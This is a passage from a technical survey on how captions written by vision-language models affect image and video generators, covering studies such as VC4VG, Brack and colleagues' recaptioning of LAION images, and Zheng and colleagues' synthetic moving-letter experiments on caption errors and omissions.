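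Cosmos 3 also shows how difficult it can be to trace a generator's learned associations to their source. The mid-sized version, Cosmos3-Nano, started from Qwen3-VL 8B, the same model that NVIDIA fine-tuned into captioners. If the generator associated a word with a certain kind of person, the association could have come from the part that reads the prompt or from the models that wrote the captions, since both derive from Qwen3-VL 8B.

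### VC4VG: better captions and their effect on video

The clearest measurements of how a captioner affects generated video come from Du, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VC4VG*, a study by Renmin University of China and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. They asked what someone would need to know to reconstruct a video from text, and settled on five dimensions:

- Camera: shot size, angle, movement and special techniques such as slow motion
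- Subjects: their number, appearance, clothing, positions and interactions
- Motion: gradual changes in the scene, actions broken down into movements of the limbs, and paths through space
- Environment: light, weather, time of day and layout, without subjective interpretation
- Style: the visual style and the emotional ambience conveyed by colour and motion

For the last two dimensions, the captioner may not interpret the setting but should describe the mood, as long as it bases that description on visible features.

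The researchers then trained a captioner, LLaVA-Video-Gen, to write such captions. They selected 200,000 web videos of 5 to 15 seconds, discarded the original text and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write detailed descriptions. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on these videos and descriptions. To teach it the order of events, they added 21,000 videos whose meaning changes when they are played backwards, such as a video of a door opening, which then shows it closing. For these videos, Gemini expanded short captions that people had verified, and training rewarded the captioner for preferring the description that matched the direction of play.

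People wrote roughly 1,000 questions about videos to test the captions, and GPT-4o judged whether each caption contained the answers. Its judgements agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time. Gemini's captions scored 50.6% with only a general request for a detailed description and 68.9% with instructions based on the five dimensions. But without further training, LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 46.2% to 42.5% when it received detailed instructions. Fine-tuning on Gemini's captions raised it to 55.3%, and the training on order raised it to 57.0%. A small captioner may need training to follow instructions that a stronger model can follow from a prompt.

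Du and colleagues next fine-tuned the open generator CogVideoX-5B three times on 72,000 videos, each time with captions from a different captioner. One captioner was CogVLM2-Caption, which CogVideoX's developers had used to caption its original training videos. All numbers in the table are percentages, and the last four columns are VBench scores.

| Captioner for fine-tuning | Caption score | VBench total | Multiple objects | Colour | Degree of motion |
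|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 79.97 | 57.62 | 78.63 | 68.06 |
| CogVLM2-Caption | 36.2 | 81.54 | 63.33 | 79.58 | 58.33 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 46.2 | 81.79 | 70.88 | 85.21 | 59.72 |
| LLaVA-Video-Gen | 57.0 | 82.50 | 77.90 | 75.84 | 59.72 |

Generators fine-tuned on captions from higher-scoring captioners had higher total scores, but the differences were small. Fine-tuning with the weakest captioner added 1.57 points, and switching to the best one added another 0.96. The clearest gain was on prompts with several objects, where the generator trained with the best captioner scored almost 15 points higher than the one trained with the weakest. Colour scores got worse with the best captioner. All three fine-tuned generators also produced less motion than the original, which suggests that the videos or the fine-tuning caused the drop, since both were the same in all three runs.

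Three experts also compared videos for 200 prompts without knowing which generator had made them. They preferred the LLaVA-Video-Gen version to the LLaVA-Video-7B version in 61% of cases and the reverse in 10.5%. Against the CogVLM2-Caption version, the figures were 37.5% and 11.5%, a narrower gap even though CogVLM2-Caption had the lowest caption score. CogVideoX had already learned from CogVLM2-Caption's wording, so fine-tuning on similar captions may have disrupted it less. If so, the match between old and new captions matters as well as their content.

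The experts rated the camera work of the LLaVA-Video-Gen and LLaVA-Video-7B versions equal in 98.5% of cases, even though the captioners scored 51.0% and 19.3% on camera questions. Du and colleagues attribute this to the captioners' limited ability to recognize fine movement and to the small number of complex camera movements in the test prompts. The experts rated atmosphere and style equal in 99% of cases, but the prompts described each video at length, so this result does not show what the generators would do if a prompt didn't specify the mood.

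The test favoured LLaVA-Video-Gen in two ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the 200 prompts, and LLaVA-Video-Gen had learned its style of description from the same model. The researchers also chose the number of training steps that gave the best result with LLaVA-Video-Gen's captions and used that number for all three generators. Because the videos were identical, the study still supports the conclusion that captions alone can change a video generator's output, but it is weaker evidence that caption scores predict the size of the change.

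### Captioners in use

The table compares DALL-E 3 with five video systems. "All" in the last column means a model wrote every training caption, apart from those the training program dropped.

| System | Captioner and source model | Instructions or format | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI's own, built on CLIP image vectors | Fine-tuned on long descriptions | 95% |
| OpenAI's Sora | OpenAI's own, source model undisclosed | "Highly descriptive", otherwise undisclosed | All videos captioned, any mix with original text undisclosed |
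| *Motif-Video 2B* | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Fixed fields, no comments on atmosphere | All |
| *Cosmos 3* | Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B | Structured fields, including aesthetics | All |
| Wan model trained with *VidaForge* | Qwen3.6-27B, with camera labels from Gemma 4 | Four levels of detail, of which training used the most detailed | All |
| CogVideoX as fine-tuned by Du and colleagues | LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on Gemini 1.5 Pro's captions | Five dimensions, including mood | All in fine-tuning |

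Developers disagree about how much interpretation captions should contain. Motif forbids comments on atmosphere, while Du and colleagues ask for mood. *Beyond the Golden Data* (2026) prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to indicate whether a video looks realistic or cinematic, or like a home video or a TV series. Some framings therefore appear in captions because developers request them, and a study of unintended habits would have to exclude them.

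Three of the six systems use captioners from the Qwen family. The six are a small selection, but they show how one company's models can supply the wording for generators built by unrelated teams. If Qwen models describe some kind of scene in a peculiar way, several generators could learn the same peculiarity, and comparing those generators with one another would not reveal it.

*Motif-Video 2B* describes the training details of several leading commercial systems, Sora, Google's Veo 3, Kling and Runway Gen-4, as largely undisclosed. *VidaForge* reviews technical reports on video models, including the Wan, HunyuanVideo and Seedance families, and finds that they describe parts of the filtering and captioning but do not consistently specify the full recipe. One of these reports is *Seedance 2.0* (2026), on the ByteDance generator that led the public Arena ranking for text-to-video in April 2026,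 ahead of versions of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. When a company keeps its captions and captioner private, outsiders can measure a skew in the generated videos but cannot tell whether it came from the captions, the footage or a later stage of training.

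## Same images, different captions: what changes in the generator

Brack and colleagues, at Adobe and several German research institutes, ran the most direct test of how a captioner affects an image generator. They trained one generator many times on the same million images in the same order, with a different set of captions each time.

### The set-up

The pictures came from LAION, a public collection of web images with their alt text. The researchers kept only pictures that an aesthetics model scored above six. They removed duplicates, watermarked images and nudity, and cropped the rest to 512 by 512 pixels.

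Every run started from Stable Diffusion 1.1, an early version that could already produce coherent pictures and had been trained on short web captions. Each run then made four passes over the million pictures, or just under 2,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each.

The first comparison used the original alt text and three sets of dense captions, each from a different open vision-language model: LLaVA-Next with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Next with 34 billion, and InternVL2 with 76 billion. The models were instructed to write a description of at most 60 words that could serve as a prompt for an image generator.

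The published examples show that replacing alt text with machine captions can remove irrelevant text but also lose specific details. The alt text for a drawing of a woman with a sword is a headline about postponed Disney films, while all three captioners described the woman. For a photograph of a bird, the alt text is "white-bellied-blue-flycatcher-female-2", but none of the machine captions gives the species or sex. DALL-E 3's captioner also had trouble with names.

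To test the generators, the researchers took 1,085 short prompts and had GPT-4o expand each one to three greater levels of detail. Each generator made ten pictures per prompt, more than 40,000 in total. Automatic measures then scored them:

- The aesthetics model rated how attractive each picture was.
- PickScore, a model that approximates human preferences, rated how well a picture suited its prompt.
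- LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a neural network, compared pictures made from the same prompt and so measured variety.

### Better prompt following, less attractive pictures

PickScore rose with the strength of the captioner, and InternVL2's captions gave by far the best result. On the shortest prompts, the generators trained on captions from the weaker LLaVA captioners scored below the one trained on alt text, and even below Stable Diffusion 1.1, the model they had started from. The generator trained on InternVL2's captions improved at every level of prompt detail.

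Brack and colleagues attribute the ranking to accuracy, since the LLaVA models invented more details, such as the colours of a bird. But InternVL2 also kept close to the requested length, while the LLaVA models often did not, and it added more framing. It described the woman with the sword using the phrases "dramatic atmosphere" and "fierce combat readiness", while the larger LLaVA model listed her pose, red top and black hair. The comparison shows that the choice of captioner matters, but it can't separate the effects of accuracy, length and framing.

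The aesthetics scores showed the opposite pattern. All the generators improved on Stable Diffusion 1.1, as expected after training on attractive pictures, but the one trained on alt text improved most. The differences were modest, since the published chart spans only 0.4 points, but they must come from the captions because the training pictures were identical. They contradict the DALL-E 3 paper's conclusion that synthetic captions had no downside.

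The researchers attribute the loss to the competition for network capacity described earlier, but one of their later runs suggests that attractive pictures do not depend on noisy captions. When InternVL2 wrote captions of about five words, they were much more accurate than the alt text, yet the generator's pictures were about as attractive as those of the alt-text version. The loss thus seems to depend on how detailed the captions are, not on whether a machine wrote them.

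### Why short prompts gave grey backgrounds

The aesthetics gap between the generators trained on alt text and on InternVL2's dense captions was widest on the shortest prompts. On these prompts, many of the dense-caption generator's pictures had the grey backgrounds mentioned earlier. Pictures made from the same prompt also looked much alike, and LPIPS measurements confirmed the loss of variety. The paper's explanation is that captions that describe everything give a generator few examples of prompts that leave most things open, so it falls back on the most generic choice.

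A second possible explanation is selective mention, as with the captioner that noted the weather only when it rained. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs of vases have a plain grey background. A dense captioner omits the background from 60% of its captions for those photographs, because there is little to describe, but from only 2% of its captions for the other 900. The captions that don't mention a background then belong to 60 plain photographs and 18 others, so a perfect generator given the prompt "a vase" would show a plain background 77% of the time. If the people who write alt text leave out the background 90% of the time, whatever it looks like, the figure stays at 10%.

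These numbers are invented, and Brack and colleagues did not count how often their captioners omitted backgrounds. But the example shows how a thorough captioner could narrow a generator's defaults without making any mistakes.

### Attempts to restore variety

The researchers tried several ways of making InternVL2's captions more varied. They checked the main results on GenAI-Bench, a separate set of prompts, using VQA-Score, for which a vision-language model judges whether a picture shows what its prompt describes. Brack and colleagues report these averages:

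| Training captions | VQA-Score |
|---|---|
| Alt text | 0.602 |
| InternVL2, up to 60 words | 0.658 |
| InternVL2, random length | 0.650 |
| InternVL2, random length, new caption on each pass | 0.655 |
| InternVL2, random length, written in personas | 0.631 |

Captions of random length worked best overall. The captioner received a different word limit for each picture, and the resulting generator had the highest PickScores. It also recovered much of the lost attractiveness, especially on the shortest prompts, and some of the lost variety. Its VQA-Score was slightly lower than that of the generator trained on dense captions, so the evidence on whether random length weakens prompt following is mixed. The project page by Brack and colleagues recommends random lengths of 5 to 50 words.

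Both explanations of the grey backgrounds predict that training on short captions would fix them. Short captions make short prompts familiar to the generator. They also make omissions less informative, because a captioner limited to five words has to leave out the background whether it is a busy street or a blank wall.

A second method changed how the captioner chose its words. A language model picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less common. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave slightly better-looking and more varied pictures with no loss in prompt following. The researchers manually checked some captions written at this setting and found no false descriptions.

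Writing a new caption for each picture on every training pass brought no clear benefit. The generated pictures were slightly more attractive and their VQA-Score rose a little, but their PickScore fell. Even when training used only about 66,000 pictures, repeated 15 times, new captions did no better than repeated ones.

The most ambitious attempt used 20 personas, including a photographer, a biologist, a detective, a poet and a child. InternVL2 first selected the personas that suited a picture, then wrote captions of several lengths in each one. For a photograph of two smoothie bowls, the student's caption listed strawberries, kiwi, pomegranate seeds and edible flowers on a white wooden surface, while the poet's opened with "A symphony of colors and flavors".

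The captions were as varied as the researchers had hoped, but the generator followed prompts much less well. Using personas erased about 40% of the VQA-Score gain that ordinary random-length captions had made over alt text. Brack and colleagues do not explain the drop. A likely reason is that the poet's phrase would suit thousands of pictures of food and takes up space that could have been used to name the fruit.

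This run comes closest to a test of framing, because several personas were instructed to interpret what they saw. The artist was to convey emotion and atmosphere, and the travel blogger was to explain what made a place worth visiting. The result suggests that heavy interpretation makes captions less useful. It does not show whether the pictures took on a persona's outlook, because one generator learned from all the personas together and the scores measured only prompt following, attractiveness and variety. One could test this by training a separate generator on each persona's captions and comparing their pictures for plain prompts.

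### Men and women in 150 occupations

In the study's last experiment, each generator made 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations, and the FairFace classifier labelled the people as male or female in appearance. Brack and colleagues compared these labels with the training pictures for those occupations and with the gendered words in the captions. The table gives the average share of men or male terms.

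| Training captions | In the captions | In the training pictures | In the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.1 as it was) | – | – | 52% |
| Alt text | 41% | 68% | 62% |
| InternVL2, dense | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| InternVL2, random length | 67% | 68% | 70% |

Training on the same pictures with InternVL2's captions instead of alt text raised the share of men in the generated pictures by eight percentage points. This is a direct measurement of transfer as defined here. Each generator made 15,000 pictures, so random variation in generation could explain only about one point of the difference, although the result might vary more between training runs.

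InternVL2's captions mentioned men about as often as the pictures showed them, and the generator ended up close to the same figure. The imbalance came from the training pictures, which were heavily male, rather than from a bias in InternVL2, and accurate captions helped the generator reproduce it. With a balanced set of pictures, equally accurate captions might well have moved the generator towards balance.

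The version trained on alt text is harder to explain. The share of men in its images rose from 52% to 62%, even though only 41% of the gendered terms in its captions were male. If the generator had copied the proportions in its captions, the share of men would have fallen.

But when a prompt has no gendered word, the captions that matter most are those that also lack one, as the earlier analysis of Stable Diffusion's web captions suggested. Suppose there are 680 men and 320 women, the same ratio as in the training pictures, and the alt text includes a gendered word for 20% of the men and 61% of the women. Male terms then make up 41% of the gendered words, as in the study. The captions without a gendered word belong to 544 men and 125 women, so a perfect generator would produce 81% men for a neutral prompt.

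The measured 62% is well below 81%, possibly because much alt text has little to do with its picture. The generator would then have learned less about each occupation from such text and stayed closer to its starting point of 52%. The study does not report the share of men among captions without gendered words, which would be needed to check this.

The results also varied widely between occupations, which the averages don't show. For bakers, electrical engineers and taxi drivers, the generators trained on machine captions roughly matched the training pictures. For psychologists, men made up less than 30% of the people in the pictures and captions but about 80% of those in the generated images. The training set contained few psychologists, so the generators may have relied on older associations from Stable Diffusion 1.1 or its text encoder.

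Brack and colleagues suspect that the training pictures influence gender balance more than the captions do, although they found only a weak correlation. They conclude that neither the pictures nor the captions are enough to predict the output. Their results support a narrower claim than the paper's heading that captions "strongly influence model bias". Captions changed the average by eight points, and the direction of the change depended on the pictures.

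### What a small, partly trained generator can show

Continued training suits this kind of comparison because every run begins from the same network. But Stable Diffusion 1.1 had already been trained on short web captions, which may have given the alt-text version an advantage, much as familiar wording may have helped CogVideoX in the video study. After fewer than 2,000 further steps, many of the generator's associations probably still came from its earlier training. The eight-point change could be larger or smaller in generators trained from scratch on each set of captions.

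The encoder's 77-token limit also kept the dense captions fairly short. With training captions as long as Motif's, short prompts could cause worse problems because the mismatch would be greater. Brack and colleagues argue that small experiments usually predict how larger models behave, but they tested only one architecture at one size and used automatic scores, with which human judges might have disagreed.

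### Longer captions and training from scratch

Experiments from 2026 remove some of these limitations. To design their generator i1, Zeng and colleagues trained many test versions from scratch, each with about 0.9 billion parameters and a text limit of 256 tokens. For the captioning tests, they used 13.7 million pictures from ImageNet-22K, a collection of labelled photographs, and repeated each picture almost 19 times during training.

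In their comparison of five captioners, as in the earlier result, stronger captioners produced generators that follow prompts better. All five belonged to the Qwen family and ranged from a 2-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The captioners that gave the best results also tended to write the longest captions, so here too the effects of quality and length are hard to separate. Since the models are related, the comparison also can't show what happens when a team switches to a captioner with a different style.

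The researchers then mixed long and one-sentence captions in different proportions and tested the generators on GenEval, whose prompts are very short. They also tried repeating each prompt 12 times in a row and having a language model expand it into a paragraph.

| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
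| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

A generator trained only on long captions almost failed on the original prompts. Repeating the prompt nearly tripled the score without adding information, which is good evidence that length alone caused much of the failure. But GenEval checks objects, colours, numbers and positions, not backgrounds. A prompt that repeats "a vase" 12 times still doesn't mention a background, so the result doesn't show whether omission contributes to the grey backgrounds.

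Zeng and colleagues chose to train only on long captions and expand every prompt. But when 60% of the captions were long, their generator scored just as well on expanded prompts as it did with only long captions, and more than twice as well on the original prompts. Other developers keep some short captions. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a commercial image generator trained mainly on long captions, with short and medium ones included throughout.

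Hugging Face's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* proposes adding short captions only in a final round of training, because long ones speed up the early stages. In its test, a generator trained on long captions had an FID of 18.20, compared with 36.84 for one trained on one-line captions. FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The attractive pictures that five-word captions gave in the Stable Diffusion experiment don't necessarily contradict this result, because that generator could already produce images when the experiment began, and an aesthetics score does not measure resemblance to real photographs.

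The two caption styles in the Hugging Face test differed in framing as well as length. The sample long caption for a photograph of a rabbit includes the judgements "rustic and charming" and "gentle and heartwarming", while the short one mentions only a rabbit on a wooden table. The test did not measure the effect of this difference in framing.

Zeng and colleagues also compared one caption per picture with five. On the full collection, the effect was small and uneven. The score on one test of prompt following fell from 83.72 to 83.56, while the score on another, which also rates appearance, rose from 50.8 to 51.9. Five captions helped more when the researchers reduced the number of pictures. With 400,000 pictures, training repeated each one about 640 times, far more than the 15 repeats at which Brack and colleagues had found no benefit. Extra captions may matter only when training would otherwise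 repeat the same picture-caption pair hundreds of times.

### Variety in recent generators

If dense captions make a generator's pictures for short prompts less varied, generators from the recaptioning era should show less variety for such prompts than older ones. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, 2026) found such a trend across 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They had each generator make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, trained a classifier on those pictures and tested it on real photographs. A classifier that has seen only one kind of teapot will miss most real teapots, so its accuracy partly reflects how varied the pictures were.

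| Source of the training pictures, using only category names as prompts | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 28.2% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% |

The decline was uneven, but newer generators generally did worse, even though they followed prompts better. Their pictures were still easy to recognise, and the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly identified 97.9% of new pictures from the same generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one similar generated picture. Many of the weaker generators produced pictures concentrated in a small part of the real range. In the samples, newer generators often centred the object against a blurred or plain background.

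When the prompts were two- or three-sentence descriptions of real photographs, coverage rose sharply, and the newer generators gained most. So they can produce varied pictures, but only when the prompt specifies the variation, as one would expect after training on dense captions.

It doesn't prove that the captions were responsible, because the generators also differed in architecture, training pictures and later tuning. Some developers train on pictures made by other generators, which can also narrow the output. In tests for *MONET* (2026), a public training dataset, relying heavily on generated pictures reduced variety, and making a quarter of the pictures real restored much of it. Plain backgrounds can also come from the pictures. Lee and colleagues noticed flat-coloured backgrounds while training Krea 2 and filtered out the pictures that seemed to cause them. Only the Stable Diffusion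 experiment held the pictures fixed, so it is the best evidence that captions alone can produce this effect.

*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) found that recent generators' output varied less as prompts grew longer, even in features the prompts left open. In the classifier study, every picture had its own detailed description, so much of the variety came from the prompts. When that study's researchers used each description for five pictures instead of one, the generators that had benefited most from detailed prompts lost more than the others. Someone who types one long prompt and asks for ten pictures may therefore get ten similar ones.

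## Wrong and missing details in video captions

Comparisons between captioners show that captions matter, but they can't measure how much a wrong colour or a missing direction harms training, because nobody knows exactly how many details in real captions are wrong. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues, at Meta and Purdue University, avoided this problem by generating both captions and videos with a program. Each video shows one to three letters moving across a black background. Because the program generates the videos, the researchers know every correct detail and can add errors or omissions to the captions at any rate.

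### Videos of moving letters

Each letter is one of 52 characters (capitals and small letters) and has one of 8 fonts, 10 colours, 3 sizes and 8 rotations, plus a direction and a speed. The caption includes all of these, along with the start and end coordinates and any bounce off an edge. The clips are about two seconds long.

The researchers trained a video generator with 800 million parameters from scratch 35 times on the same 50,000 videos. Each run used a different combination of caption precision (seven levels) and recall (five levels), both ranging from 1 down to 0.3. At a precision of 0.7, they replaced each stated attribute with a random wrong value 30% of the time. At a recall of 0.7, they left out each attribute 30% of the time.

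For the test, each generator received correct and complete captions of 6,000 new videos, without guidance. Since these captions describe every detail, a perfect generator would reproduce the videos almost exactly. The main score compares the area of the letters, pixel by pixel, with the original:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the score is in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB means the squared error has doubled. Compression limits the score to 22 or 23 dB. A blank black frame would score about 4.8 dB on a pure red letter, so a score of 4 or 5 dB is little better than drawing nothing. Other programs measured the colour, size, direction and speed of the generated letters.

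### Wrong details did more damage than missing ones

| Training captions | Fidelity of the letters | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 12.3 dB | 0.95 |
| 50% of details missing | 5.4 dB | 0.39 |
| 50% of details wrong | 5.0 dB | 0.21 |
| 70% of details missing | 4.8 dB | – |
| 70% of details wrong | 4.3 dB | 0.08 |

Errors and omissions reduced fidelity by similar amounts, but errors hurt colour much more than omissions did. Zheng and colleagues also compared pairs of runs with the precision and recall values swapped, such as precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 against precision 0.5 and recall 0.9. On average, the run with higher precision did better on colour, size, direction and speed.

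Poor captions also slowed training. The researchers measured how much computing each run needed to reach a fixed error on correctly captioned videos. Runs with a recall of 0.3 needed two to four times as much computing as with perfect captions, except the run whose precision was also 0.3, which never reached that error.

These losses are much larger than the formula for p(x|c) predicts. The ten colours are equally common, so at a precision of 0.5, half of the letters captioned "red" are red, and each of the other nine colours accounts for 5.6%. A perfect generator would show the named colour 50% of the time, but the real one did so only 21% of the time. The formula also predicts that a guidance scale of 2 would raise the share to 90%, because red is nine times as likely as each other colour. But guidance helped this generator less than the one trained on incomplete captions.

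Zheng and colleagues explain that guidance amplifies wrong colours as well as right ones. But the errors were spread evenly over nine colours, so the right colour should still have been the most likely. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), classifiers of handwritten digits trained with this kind of noise stayed accurate as long as the correct label remained the most likely by a small margin. Memorisation may explain why the video generator did not cope as well. The coordinates make nearly every caption unique, and training repeated each video 200 times. If a video kept the same faulty caption throughout, the generator could learn to match that video with that caption, errors included, instead of averaging the errors out.

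Colour accuracy fell to 0.39 when captions omitted details, even though every colour they mentioned was correct. Some of the damage that the study attributes to omission may come from testing only with complete prompts. At a recall of 0.5, only 0.8% of captions for a single letter mention all seven of its attributes, so complete prompts were unlike almost all the captions used in training. Image generators trained on dense captions had the opposite mismatch, and produced bland pictures when given short prompts.

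### The steep fall between 0.99 and 0.95

With complete captions, most of the loss from wrong details came as precision fell from 0.99 to 0.95. Fidelity dropped from 12.4 dB to 6.6 dB over that range, which is 5.8 of the 8.1 dB lost between perfect captions and a precision of 0.3. Zheng and colleagues report the same threshold in the appendix, which breaks down the results by number of letters.

This is partly because small error rates add up over a long caption. A caption for three letters states at least 21 attributes. At a precision of 0.99, 81% of such captions are entirely correct, but at 0.95 only 34% are.

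But accumulated errors don't explain the whole fall. At a precision of 0.95, a perfect generator would get all seven attributes of a letter right about 70% of the time. Even if the remaining letters scored only 4.3 dB, the average would be about 10 dB, well above the measured 6.6 dB.

The exact threshold is uncertain, because the researchers trained only one generator for each combination of precision and recall. The breakdown by number of letters uses the same 35 generators, so it is not independent confirmation. Other results suggest that single runs vary considerably. For example, at a recall of 0.9, a precision of 0.5 increased the compute required 3.62 times, but a precision of 0.3 increased it only 2.35 times. Scores stayed low at every precision below 0.95, so the damage is real, but the steepest change could appear at a different precision if the experiment were repeated.

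An earlier experiment with photographs found a gradual decline. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, used about 8,000 photographs with human-written captions. They had a language model introduce mistakes into a chosen share of the sentences, and they gave each photograph up to three extra captions describing parts of it. They then fine-tuned the image generator PixArt-α on 20 combinations of these changes and tested how well it handled colours, shapes, textures and relations between objects.

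| Sentences without added mistakes | Main caption only | With three extra captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.257 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

A short correct caption gave better results than one almost three times as long with mistakes in every sentence (0.320 against 0.300). Extra detail helped most when the captions were unreliable. But this test was milder than the one with letters, because the altered sentences were still mostly true and PixArt-α could generate pictures before the experiment began.

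Cheng and colleagues also compared three real captioners. BLIP-2 named about two things per picture, and an automatic check rated 93% of its statements correct. Uform named more than six things per picture, but only 83% of its statements were rated correct. Generators trained on BLIP-2's captions scored slightly higher on average than those trained on uform's, although uform's captions gave better colours. LLaVA's captions were the best, naming almost five things per picture with 91% of statements rated correct. However, the check used a LLaVA model, which may have favoured LLaVA's captions.

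A few random errors can even improve a generator by some measures. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) swapped captions between randomly chosen web images. Swapping up to 7.5% of the captions made the generated pictures more varied and closer to real photographs overall, and raised their CLIP scores. These measures don't check whether each detail is right, so the results don't contradict the experiment with letters. Slight noise in the captions may make the output more natural and varied but harder to control precisely.

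### Guidance and fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage

When 30% of the caption details were wrong and another 30% were missing, strong guidance raised size accuracy from 0.66 to 0.80 and direction accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97. Fidelity rose only from 5.0 to 6.3 dB, far below the 12.3 dB of the generator trained on perfect captions.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the damaged generators on up to 10,000 videos with perfect captions. For generators trained on wrong details, this recovered at most 55% of the lost fidelity, on scenes with one letter after training at a precision of 0.9. At a precision of 0.7, it recovered 43% for one letter but only 11% for three. At 0.5 and below, it recovered almost none.

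Mild omissions were much easier to repair. Fine-tuning restored all of the lost fidelity after training at a recall of 0.9, but less than 20% at 0.7 and below. The researchers suggest that a generator trained on incomplete captions only has to learn the missing details, whereas one trained on false captions first has to unlearn the errors. If developers finish training on a small, carefully captioned set, associations learned from earlier captions could therefore remain.

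### What a generator shows when captions never mention an attribute

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of one attribute (size, colour or direction) and left the rest of each caption complete. For each attribute, they trained four generators from different random starting points. They then used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare how often each value of the attribute appeared in the generated and training videos.

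According to the formula, nothing should change, and a perfect generator would produce all three sizes in the same proportions as the footage. Direction came close to this, with an average divergence of 0.006. The captions still gave the start and end positions, which largely determine the direction.

Size and colour drifted more, with averages of 0.029 and 0.099, and the generators drifted towards different values. In a simpler version of the experiment, the divergence for size reached 0.44, about what would result if one size appeared in three quarters of the videos. The dominant size varied from one generator to another. Generators trained without text stayed close to the original mix, with a divergence of 0.03. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drift to how the generator handles text with no information about size, which gives it a strong but arbitrary default.

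This kind of default comes from chance in training rather than from the captioner, because the four generators differed even though their captions and videos were the same. An experimenter who trains one generator per captioner could therefore mistake a random default for the captioner's influence. Training several generators per captioner would distinguish the two.

In real image collections, defaults are less arbitrary. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 image generators on 100 everyday things, using prompts that left attributes such as shape or colour open. It counted a default when one value appeared at least 80% of the time. For example, 98% of the cookies were round. Depending on the generator, 39% to 56% of object-attribute combinations showed a default.

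To find the source, they searched the training data of three Stable Diffusion versions for web images whose captions mentioned an object but not the attribute. They then used the same captions as prompts and compared how often each value appeared in the training images and the generated images. The correlation was between 0.73 and 0.88, and the variety was similar. With new prompts, the correlation fell to between 0.61 and 0.72.

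The formula predicts this pattern. People rarely write "yellow banana" because they take the colour for granted, so captions that mention a banana without its colour mostly describe yellow ones. The footage had equal numbers of letters of each size, so the generator had no imbalance to copy and its small random preferences became visible.

Rassin and colleagues did not retrain a generator with the attributes added to the captions, so their study can't separate the effect of omission from that of the images. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.85 even when comparing a generator's defaults with all training images of an object, regardless of their captions. This suggests that the images account for much of the pattern. One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but rarely appeared when a prompt just mentioned a bird. Selective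 mention would explain this if captions usually note when a bird is flying, but the study did not test it.

### Random errors and repeated errors

The main limitation of the experiment with letters is that its errors were random. If a caption gave the wrong colour for a red letter, it could be any of the other nine colours. A real captioner tends to make the same mistake in similar situations, and a generator can learn a repeated mistake as if it were the meaning of the word.

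Suppose a collection contains 500 clips of objects moving left and 500 of objects moving right. The table shows what a perfect generator without guidance would learn from the captions of three invented captioners.

| Captioner's mistake | Caption precision | "Moves left" produces leftward motion | "Moves right" produces rightward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the direction at random in 30% of clips | 70% | 70% | 70% |
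| Writes "right" for 60% of the leftward clips | 70% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Always swaps left and right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two cases, the captions have the same precision, but the generator learns different things from them. In the last case, every caption is wrong, but the words still distinguish the two directions perfectly. The generator would learn the reversed meanings consistently, so a user who typed "left" would get rightward motion every time. Training on such captions might not make the videos less sharp or require more computing. The experiment with letters can't settle this, because none of its runs used repeated errors. DALL-E 3's invented species names are a related case.

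Current vision-language models do make patterned mistakes about motion. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple clips of one object moving left, right, up or down, much like the videos of letters. Most models chose the correct direction little more often than the 25% expected by chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5%. Where models did better than chance, the researchers attribute most of the gain to a preference for certain answers, as in the second row of the table. LLaVA-Video-7B, the model behind Du and colleagues' captioner, scored 27.6%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the direction from the model's internal signals more than 95% of the time, so the model had the information but did not connect it to the correct words.

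Unbalanced training data can produce such preferences. *CaMo* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on automatically written descriptions of camera movement, most of which described small sideways pans. The model soon described only the most common movements. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), every model tested on driving videos leaned strongly towards answering that the car had not changed lanes, which is the usual case on the road. If a captioner did the same, many lane changes would be captioned as ordinary driving, and a generator trained on those captions would sometimes produce lane changes that users hadn't requested.

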